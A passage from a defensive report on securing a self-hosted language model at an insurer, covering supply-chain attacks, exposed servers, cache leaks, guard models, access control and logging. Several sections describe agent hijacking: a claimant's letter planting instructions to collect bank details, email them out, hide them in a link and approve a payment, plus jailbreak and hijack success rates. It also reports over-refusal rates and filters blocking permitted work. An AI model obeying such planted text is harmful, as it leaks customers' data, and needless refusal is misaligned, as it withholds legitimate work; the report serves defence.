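On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to an internet address that imitated LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), reports that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations and affected 434,000 software pipelines.

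Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image escaped because it specified exact versions of its components, but the image did not protect them in October. In May, LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published a file containing an internal master key. They quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how an attacker used the key to take control of the company's code repositories. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a version containing malware, both on PyPI and as a container image, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

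The poisoned release stayed up for less than three hours, but users downloaded it about 49,000 times. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. In Singapore, those hours ran from early evening until after midnight. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

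A company that waited a week before installing routine updates would have avoided both attacks. But waiting is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two serious flaws in LiteLLM six days before the October attack. LiteLLM had loosened its approval rules that week to publish fixes faster, although Jensen and Wang think the attacker could have changed the rules anyway.

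### Servers open to everyone

Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Nearly half advertised tool calling. If such a host is connected to company files, a stranger may be able to read them by asking the model for a summary.

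Most of these machines were not frontier-class company servers. Many were on home or telecom networks, 36% appeared in the scans only once, and the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters. About 23,000 hosts were consistently online and produced most of the activity. Attackers were looking for such targets. Decoy AI servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

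On 25 February 2026, Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that could leak other users' conversations and keys from the server's memory. Their release notes didn't describe the update as a security fix, and researchers didn't disclose the flaw until 5 May (NewMaxx, 2026). A company that updated only in response to security warnings would have stayed vulnerable for 69 days after the fix came out.

### What a shared cache can reveal

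Legitimate users can also learn about one another's prompts through the cache. A prompt gets a faster answer when its opening text is already in the cache. An employee could guess how a colleague's prompt began, send the guess and time the response. A quick answer suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

The guess has to match from the first word, including the chat tool's standing instructions, so the method works best on standard letters in which only a name or a diagnosis changes. Other traffic makes the timings less reliable. Each guess enters the cache, so repeating it straight away reveals little.

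vLLM can prevent this with a cache salt, an extra value attached to each request. Two requests share cached results only if their salts match. The gateway should set the salt, since a user who could choose it might copy someone else's.

Separate caches slow the server and use more memory. Suppose the insurer's 2,000 claims staff send requests of 4,000 tokens, 3,000 of them the same standing instructions. With a shared cache, the server usually has to process only the other 1,000. With one cache per person, the copies of the instructions would total 6 million tokens, about 20 times what the H200 cluster for Kimi K3 could hold. The server would have to discard most of the copies and process the instructions again.

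If the model had to process the instructions again for every request, it would process four times as much input. At 50 requests per person per day over 250 working days, that would add 75 billion tokens a year, worth about $200,000 at the difference between Moonshot's prices for fresh and cached input. Giving each team its own cache is a sensible compromise when its members can already open the same files, and ten such caches would hold only 30,000 tokens of instructions.

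Before version 0.30.0, a flaw in the isolation feature meant that a malformed salt could crash vLLM when vLLM was connected to LMCache's shared server, according to The Hacker News. In October, a GitHub user also alleged that strangers could read different customers' cached data in LMCache without logging in, but the developers had not confirmed this.

### Confidential computing on rented machines

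Encryption normally protects data on disk and on the network, but a server has to decrypt a letter before a model can summarise it. On a rented machine, someone who controls the cloud company's host software could then read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The main processor encrypts the memory of the insurer's virtual machine with a key that the host software can't obtain. The processor and the accelerator encrypt the data they exchange, and the accelerator blocks the host from reading its memory.

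The insurer also needs proof that it is using a protected machine. In a step called attestation, the chips sign a report of the firmware and software they have loaded, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The insurer compares the report with the versions it approved. It releases the key that decrypts its fine-tuned weights, and sends letters, only if the versions match.

The accelerator's arithmetic runs at normal speed, so most of the slowdown comes from encrypting transfers. In 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, the slowdown was below about 7% for typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. A 7% slowdown on the 16 B200s in the earlier example would waste about $93,000 of rent a year. Those benchmarks used a single chip, but Kimi K3 needs many that exchange data constantly. A cache that spills into main memory or onto disks would add more encrypted transfers.

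Physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use such keys to make an unprotected Nvidia accelerator appear protected. The attacker has to open the machine and also control its software. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder or a curious administrator than against a technician with physical access, or a government that can compel the cloud company to cooperate.

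Confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in vLLM, because an attacker who takes over vLLM is already inside the protected area, so an insurer should secure its own software first. After that, confidential computing is worth the cost on rented machines if the data is sensitive and the insurer trusts the cloud company's physical security more than its administrators. On machines the insurer owns, it mainly protects against the insurer's own staff.

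### A minimum configuration

Four rules would have prevented or limited most of these incidents:

| Rule | In practice | What it would have limited |
|---|---|---|
| No public endpoint | Only the gateway accepts requests, and only from the company's own network | Strangers' use of exposed Ollama hosts |
| Default-deny outbound traffic | Each server can contact only the addresses on a short list | The theft of credentials through LiteLLM |
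| Segmented networks | Traffic between the model servers has its own network, which laptops and other systems can't reach | The flaws in LMCache, llama.cpp and the ShadowMQ servers |
| A patch deadline | Staff install urgent fixes within three days | Known flaws that attackers are already using |

Blocking outbound traffic by default is more practical for an inference server than for most servers, because it rarely needs the internet once the weights are on disk. The gateway is harder to restrict if it also forwards requests to outside providers. It should hold as few keys as possible, and none of these programs should run with administrator rights.

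The three-day limit comes from a case in late summer 2026. JFrog's Artifactory, which companies use to store approved software, had a flaw that could give a stranger administrator access. A company might keep its approved model files in the same kind of store. JFrog published fixes on 28 August, and attackers began using the flaw within days, according to *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026). On 2 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 5 September to install the fix, according to *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026), which adds that versions more than 18 months old were out of support and had no fix listed.

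The insurer could hold routine updates for a week to see whether anyone reports malware, then install each one within a month, even if the release notes don't mention security. For an urgent fix, someone has to compare the risk of leaving the flaw unpatched with the risk that the release contains malware, and test the update on an isolated machine before installing it.

A company also has to repeat its checks on the model's answers when it updates the inference server. Running the full Kimi set for every vLLM release would cost around $43,000 a year in rented H200s at the 2026 pace of releases, and each run would take 15 hours of a three-day deadline. To do the runs, a company without a second cluster would have to take the service down or rent machines at short notice.

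### The staff it takes, and what a provider does

Four engineers can share an emergency rota, each on call one week in four, but watching the alerts continuously takes more people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. Most companies would have to add the model servers to an existing security team's duties or pay an outside firm to monitor them. The alerts sent to that firm shouldn't contain prompts.

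Providers face the same flaws. Oligo lists Baseten, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the organisations that had adopted SGLang. In some respects providers have a harder task, because they have to accept requests from the internet and keep thousands of unrelated customers apart. They also have to detect fraud and criminal use. SentinelLABS notes that the leading providers have dedicated teams for this and limit how fast customers can send requests. An insurer with an internal service can avoid many of these problems by making the server unreachable from outside.

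A provider can fix security flaws faster, since its specialists may learn of them before the public does and one repair protects every customer. An insurer that already runs sensitive databases around the clock could probably secure a text-only internal model to a similar standard. If its engineers can't reliably install an urgent fix over a holiday weekend, a managed service is safer, even though it exposes the prompts to another company.

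### Evidence still missing

Breach records that separate self-hosted models from managed ones would help most, especially if they included the number of servers in each group and how long each operator took to install fixes. Counts of exposed Ollama machines can't replace these records because they leave out well-defended servers. Buyers of confidential computing also need independent speed tests of a model as large as Kimi K3 running across several machines under normal traffic.

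A company can test its defences before it puts real letters on the server. It could give outside testers an ordinary employee's laptop and two weeks to try to reach the prompts, the weights or the gateway's keys. It should also run an unannounced patch drill on a Friday evening and measure how long its staff take to update every server and confirm that the model still works.

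## What replaces the provider's safeguards?

A well-defended server keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't control what employees ask the model to do or what instructions reach it in a customer's letter. Closed services have system-level safeguards for this, such as filters and monitoring, which aren't included with downloaded model weights.

The company gets only model-level safeguards, which are the refusal habits trained into the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards. A developer worried about misuse can delay a release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

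### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without added filters, as a company would receive the model, and tested the American models with their usual filters on. The comparison therefore reflects what each kind of customer gets, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of filters.

In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. That jailbreak also tended to make the answers less detailed.

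However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent. In these tasks, it had up to 300 turns to build an attack on a browser engine. The tasks lacked the openly malicious wording of the first test, so the model's refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is phrased. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks either.

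GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

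Closed models have gaps too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When a document gives the orders

Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means making an AI agent follow instructions planted in the data it reads. For example, a claimant might add a line to a medical letter telling the insurer's assistant to email the customer's file to an outside address. The attack can work because an agent usually receives its trusted instructions and the letter as one stream of text, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains.

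CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 public attack strings and used the most effective one for each combination of malicious task and hiding place. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps writing new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

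Attacks tailored to a specific model can succeed much more often than existing ones. In CAISI's earlier work on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one written for that model succeeded 81%. The average success rate across five malicious tasks also rose from 57% to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each.

GLM-5.2 looks much better than the Chinese models CAISI tested a year earlier. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American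 models. These results apply directly to self-hosting because CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI didn't publish hijacking results in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but the model was one of 13 targeted in a public red-teaming competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent also hid the attack from its user. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the contestants hijacked every model at least once.

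Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 15 tries against Kimi and 139 against Claude. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, had the highest rate at 8.5%, so closed models weren't always safer. The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a claimant without that information would probably need more tries.

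Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's own open-weight model, gives newer results. Reflection planted one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in the data that agents read. It then repeated the test with a short policy in the agents' standing instructions that told them to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any orders in it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on Reflection's two test sets.

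| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% and 3.6% | 0.3% and 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32.5% and 38.6% | 5.2% and 11.6% |
| Inkling | 43.4% and 45.4% | 1.1% and 4.6% |

Inkling and gpt-oss, which a company might choose because they are American, did worse on this test than the leading Chinese models. But the test used a standard attack that developers may have trained against, and Reflection warns that the results don't cover attackers who adapt. The policy is still worth adding because it takes one paragraph of text and usually changed the agents' success at ordinary tasks by only a few percentage points.

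### Guard models and what they cost

A company can also put a classifier in front of the model to check requests and another behind it to check answers. Many of these classifiers are guard models, small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 guard models in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their team makes one of them, so the table shows only guards from other developers.

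| Guard model | Parameters | Injection attempts caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 74% | 4% | 13% | 15 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 90% | 3% | 10% | 72 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83% | 3% | 8% | 153 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66% | 7% | 38% | 86 ms |

The injection attempts were in English. The other two error rates come from Russian requests assembled by the team, which paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as fascism and the history of fascism. Ordinary insurance letters should cause fewer false alarms than these harmless requests. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since users of Kimi K3 already waited more than nine seconds for the first token in Lambda's test.

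The filter has to check retrieved documents and the results of tool calls as well as what the user types. If the insurer checks only what the analyst types, a malicious instruction inside the medical letter reaches the model unchecked.

Policy models are more flexible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b lets a company write its rules in ordinary language, so an insurer could prohibit sending medical details to a garage without training a new classifier. But in a comparison in *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard did worse at detecting harmful text than a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. It is also slower, taking about 0.45 seconds per response on one A100 chip and costing about $0.001, according to *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026). Checking the insurer's 100,000 daily summaries would cost about $100 a day.

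Giving staff a reason they can audit also takes extra time. The basic classifiers in *RealGuard* (2026) take 29 to 68 milliseconds per verdict, and the paper's method for generating reasons adds roughly 220 to 245 milliseconds. The insurer could request reasons only when the filter flags something.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the insurer's employees send a million requests, of which 200 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a better result than any guard in the table achieved.

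| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 190 | 9,998 | 10,188 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,802 | 989,812 |

The filter raises about 10,190 alarms, and only 190 of them (1.9%) are real. When real cases are rare, false alarms outnumber them. This is called the base-rate problem, and it also affects backdoor detectors. The insurer sends a million requests in ten working days, so reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would occupy more than four people full-time.

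Catching more attacks would hardly help, since a filter that caught all 200 would still raise 9,998 false alarms. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 1,190 alarms, 16% of them real. Tuning a filter on the company's own kind of text can greatly reduce false flags. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a tuned guard flagged one of 238 harmless requests, while an untuned model flagged 85.

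Tests that small can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several filters flagged none of 125 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for their false-alarm rate reached 2.9%. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce about 29,000 false alarms. The insurer would need to test nearly 3,700 harmless requests without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

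A slower model can recheck whatever the first filter flags. Running gpt-oss-safeguard on all 10,188 alarms would cost about $10. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, about 1,170 alarms would remain, 171 of them real. The second check may be less accurate in practice, because the same words can mislead both models.

Counting flags per employee also helps. Each of the insurer's 2,000 claims staff sends about 500 requests in ten days and would cause five false flags on average. If false flags fell at random, fewer than one employee per ten-day period would reach 15 flags. A thief who used a stolen account to send 100 malicious requests would cause about 95. An alert at 15 flags would therefore detect the thief with very little review work, although fraud investigators, who often discuss crime, would need a higher threshold. This method can't detect a single instruction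 planted in a letter, so the insurer has to guard against that by limiting what the agent is allowed to do.

### When the filter gets in the way

Some companies host a model to avoid a provider's filters, as Hugging Face did after such filters blocked its forensic work. Their complaint is fair, because a provider has to set its filters for customers it barely knows. A company that hosts its own model can set different rules for its security staff and its claims staff, but its filters can also block legitimate work. If the filter in the example blocked every request it flagged, each employee would have a legitimate request blocked every other day.

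Downloaded models also refuse some requests on their own. Reflection sent 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users to 13 open-weight models, which refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of them. Some of those prompts were probably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals was lower. Mistaken refusals are a bigger problem with sensitive subjects. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 70.8% of permissible requests in a grey area. An insurer's files describe suicides, overdoses and assaults, so it should include such cases when it compares models. Compression is a smaller concern, at least for Beam, whose four-bit version refused or redirected harmful requests almost as often as the full-precision one.

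### Which harms an internal service faces

Providers design many of their safeguards for anonymous users, some of whom may want help with a weapon. But an insurer knows its 2,000 users by name. An employee who wanted such help could download the same model at home, so an elaborate weapons filter on the claims system would do little for public safety.

Published safety scores are a poor guide to the insurer's risks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that tests open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves data privacy and bias for later versions. An insurer has more reason to worry about a leaked medical record, or a model that treats similar claimants differently, than about an employee using the model for dangerous chemistry.

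Dishonest employees and stolen accounts remain a threat. Reflection had an AI system play a malicious user who began with a legitimate task and then spent up to 15 turns pushing the agent towards a harmful one. Kimi K3 complied 7% of the time and gpt-oss-120B 47%. In ordinary conversation, however, gpt-oss refused more harmful requests than Kimi on most subjects. A company that deploys agents should therefore test how they respond to harmful requests during agentic tasks.

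For an internal summary tool, a sensible minimum is the short policy against planted instructions, a guard that checks documents as well as typed requests, and alerts based on each user's total flags. A public chatbot needs much more, because the company faces strangers, as a provider does, and has to handle messages from customers in distress. A drug company also needs more than this minimum, because its scientists have good reasons to ask sensitive biology questions and a malicious insider could do serious harm with the answers.

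### Tests that would show how much filters recover

CAISI could rerun its GLM-5.2 tests with a guard model in front of the model, and test the American models with their filters switched off. This would show how much of the gap a self-hosting company can close by adding filters. The attackers should be able to adapt to the guard as well as to the model, and the tests should record how much legitimate work the guard and model together block.

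An insurer can test its filter by running it for two weeks without blocking anything and having staff review a sample of the flags. To find out what the filter misses, its security team could plant instructions in 100 test letters. If the filter caught 95 of them, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between 89% and 98%. The team should write new letters for each round, because a filter tuned on the old ones may fail to detect most others.

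## Who may use the model, and what may it reach?

An alert that counts flagged requests per employee works only if the company knows who sent each request. Closed providers sell business services with tools for granting and revoking access, but an inference server typically checks little more than a shared key, a long password that programs send with each request. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use the service. If the insurer's 2,000 claims staff shared one key, the server couldn't identify which of them sent a request, and the insurer would have to replace the key for everyone whenever one of them left.

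An API key may not protect the whole server. vLLM's *Security* lists endpoints that accept requests without a key, including one that runs the model, one that pauses it for all users and one that can update its weights. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes keys as only "basic protection".

The company therefore has to set up sign-in, permissions and records itself, usually at the gateway. Cooley lists access controls, usage monitoring and breach notification among the duties that a hosted provider's terms might otherwise help with. At the insurer, employees would sign in with their usual company accounts. The gateway would check which models each employee's team may use, put the employee's name on each record and block every server address that employees don't need.

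Identity also matters inside the server, because requests share caches there. vLLM's developers recommend using long random values as cache salts rather than user names, which a colleague could guess. They cite research in which response times showed almost perfectly whether a prompt was in the cache, even when the matching text was only eight tokens long.

A program can label each picture it sends to vLLM so that the server doesn't process the same picture twice. If two users send different pictures under the same label, vLLM uses the first picture for both. If the chat tool labelled scanned letters by claim number, an employee who knew a number could get an answer based on a letter they weren't allowed to open.

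### Separating four rights

One administrator account can hold several rights that should belong to different people:

| Right | Who should hold it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Employees whose work needs the model, through the gateway | A thief uses a stolen account |
| Reading logs | A few investigators, who give a reason each time | A curious colleague reads medical letters |
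| Changing prompts or fine-tuned versions | A few engineers, with a colleague's approval | One edit alters every answer |
| Copying fine-tuned weights | Two people acting together | Customers' details leave with the file |

The separation can't be complete, because an engineer with full control of the server can read prompts in its memory. But the insurer can arrange routine work so that nobody needs that control, and can record each emergency in which someone uses it.

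One sentence added to the model's standing instructions, telling it to leave out evidence that supports a claim, could distort 100,000 summaries a day. Companies may guard these instructions less carefully than software because they are only a text file. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA and partner agencies, recommends keeping configurations and models under version control, with access limits and a record of every change.

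A company can also store its fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes that the server applies to the original weights. vLLM can load adapters while it is running, though this feature is off by default. If an operator turns it on, the key that lets a program send prompts to the model also lets it load an adapter. vLLM's developers advise letting only trusted administrators reach the addresses used to load adapters.

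### Public weights and private ones

NSA and partner agencies recommend isolated storage for model weights and two-person control over access to them. They don't distinguish weights that anyone can download from weights a company has trained on its own data. Keeping an unmodified copy of Kimi K3 secret achieves nothing because anyone can download it, but a tampered copy could affect every answer. Many engineers can therefore be allowed to read the weights file, provided that only the release process can replace it and the server checks its hash before loading it.

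Fine-tuned weights must be kept secret as well as protected from tampering, because a model can memorise passages from its training text and later reproduce them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner recovers memorised text without the user knowing any of it beforehand. Someone who stole a model fine-tuned on claims could try the same method.

How much they would recover is uncertain. The scanner looks for backdoor examples, which share a trigger, in models far smaller than Kimi K3. Haselhorst and colleagues saw little memorisation in their test, and a letter that appears once in a large model's training data may be harder to extract. The insurer can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, which models memorise more readily, and by replacing names and policy numbers before training.

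Adapters are also easier to steal than whole models. Copying Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours, long enough for a security team to notice. An adapter a thousandth the size would take about 12 seconds.

Fine-tuning creates a second problem, because the weights can't apply different permissions for each user. If the insurer trained a model on its salary files, any employee who could ask it questions might learn what the files contain. It is safer to fine-tune the model for style and procedure, and to have it look up confidential facts in documents when it needs them.

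### An assistant that searches company files

Suppose a claims analyst at an insurer asks an internal assistant what team leaders earn. The assistant searches the company's files and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

If the assistant searches with its own account, that account needs access to everything any employee might legitimately ask about, including the personnel department's files. When an analyst asks about salaries, the search finds the salary file and the model summarises it. A standing instruction to keep salaries secret is weak protection, because the figures are already in the prompt and the analyst can keep rewording the question.

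The assistant can instead carry the analyst's permissions:

1. The analyst signs in, and the gateway confirms who they are.
2. The gateway obtains a credential that names both the analyst and the assistant, allows only document searches and expires after a few minutes.
3. The document store checks whether the analyst may open each file before it returns any text.
4. The salary file fails that check and never reaches the model, so no wording can make the model reveal it.

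NIST recommends building on existing standards for this, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls for each agent to have its own short-lived identity, tied to a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity again before every critical operation, so an altered assistant would lose access. The records would also show that the assistant had acted for the analyst, rather than showing only the analyst, as they would with a borrowed password.

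These checks work only if the files have the right permissions. A salary file saved in a folder open to the whole company may have gone unnoticed because nobody knew where to look, but the assistant could find it in seconds. Search tools also often keep their own copy of the text and permissions. If that copy updates overnight, an employee who leaves the personnel department at noon could still search its files that afternoon. The document store should therefore check permissions at the time of the request.

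Access is harder to decide when an agent combines documents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user should see an answer that an agent has put together from many sources. For example, an analyst who may open each colleague's calendar could ask the assistant who has been ill most often. The analyst would pass the access check for every calendar, but the resulting list might be one the insurer would never have given them.

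### When a planted instruction takes over

Suppose a claimant's letter contains hidden instructions for the assistant to collect bank details from other claims, send them to an outside address and approve the claimant's payment. The insurer should assume that such an attack will sometimes work, since contestants hijacked every model in the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so a claimant might be able to reuse someone else's attack.

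| What the hijacked assistant tries | What stops it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open the salary file | The analyst's permissions | The next user may be a personnel manager |
| Collect bank details from other claims | A credential limited to the current claim | It can read everything in that claim |
| Email the details | A list of approved tools that excludes email | It can hide them in a link in its answer |
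| Send them straight to an outside server | Blocked outbound traffic | It may misuse an address on the permitted list |
| Approve the payment | A person's approval | The person may click without reading |
| Write a misleading summary | Nothing in this list | Someone has to compare it with the letter |

Programs outside the model enforce these limits, so the limits hold even if the attacker controls everything the model writes. The analyst's permissions aren't enough, because an analyst may be able to open thousands of claims. If the assistant had its own broad account, the attacker could have used it to search the whole company's data.

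The link is dangerous because the analyst's own computer opens it. Some chat programs automatically load pictures from outside addresses, and an attacker can get the model to write stolen details into such an address. Blocking the server's outbound traffic doesn't affect the analyst's computer, so the chat tool shouldn't load outside content.

Some of vLLM's defaults also weaken these limits. It can fetch images from URLs in a prompt, including internal ones, unless the operator sets a list of permitted sites. Its optional demonstration tool for running code uses a container that may be able to reach the company's network. In some multi-machine set-ups, vLLM copies nearly all of the main program's environment variables, including any passwords in them, to the other machines, so the operator should keep the credential for the document store elsewhere.

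The insurer should require a person's approval only for acts it can't easily undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If the assistant also asked before every search, an analyst with 50 documents a day and four searches per document would see 200 requests a day. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. For payments, the approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment system, because a hijacked model could describe the payment falsely.

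### Logs that investigators need and intruders want

After such an attack, investigators have to find the letter that contained the instruction, the files the assistant opened and the actions it took. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises keeping records of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes. Without a record of the retrieved sources, the insurer might see only that an analyst asked an innocent question and the assistant then behaved strangely.

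The gateway's logs can expose information that permissions protect in the original files. If a personnel manager asks about salaries, the answer is logged, and anyone who can read the log can see the salaries. The NSA and partner agencies recommend encrypting logs and keeping the encryption keys in separate, specialised hardware. The gateway should also remove any passwords and keys in the text before logging it.

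A company can keep a short record of each request separately from the request's full text. The record would list the user, time, model version, tools and document identifiers, with a hash of each document to show whether anyone changed it later. Investigators could then retrieve most documents from their original store, where the usual permissions apply.

Deleting the full text limits what a thief could steal. A year's log would contain 25 million requests, many with medical details, while a 30-day log would contain about two million. Storage cost is no reason to delete the text, because the insurer's 500 million tokens a day come to only about two gigabytes, or roughly 500 gigabytes a year.

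The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose for holding the data requires, but doesn't set a number of days. The company must tell staff that it records their requests, and customers can ask for copies of data about them. If an intruder steals the log, the company generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator. Other rules, or a court order, may require it to keep some records longer.

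A reasonable starting point is to keep full text for 30 days, short records for a year, and anything connected with an incident until the case closes. OpenAI also usually keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days. If the insurer discovered an attack after three months, it would have lost the exact prompts but could still see which files the assistant had opened. The agencies advise keeping log backups that nobody can alter, which fits these limits only if the backups expire automatically.

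### What official guidance covers

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the official document that best fits a self-hosting company. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote it for organisations that run other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in private clouds. They recommend access based on people's roles or attributes, separate accounts for users and administrators, multi-factor login and outside penetration tests. They also want the developer to provide a threat model, which describes likely attacks, but a company that only downloads a model has little power to demand one.

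The agencies do not specify how long to keep logs. They also do not specify whose permissions an assistant should use when it searches documents, which is the main question in the salary example.

NIST has been working on more specific advice. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for language-model assistants and agents as proposals in October 2026. (The title follows a September executive order that directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The outline that NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI, such as risk-scoring systems, so it is of limited help with a document assistant.

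Work on agent identity is also unfinished. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that Booth and colleagues' paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments in the autumn on whether to build a demonstration, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) published finished guidance on protecting access tokens, the credentials that programs pass to one another, from attackers. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

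NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access their task needs, sending necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so an assistant might misuse a forgotten password even if no attacker asked it to.

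The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed. They treat a planted instruction as an instruction, so the hijacked assistant's actions would not count. The insurer would still have an ordinary security incident, so its response plan should cover both kinds of incident.

### Models that nobody approved

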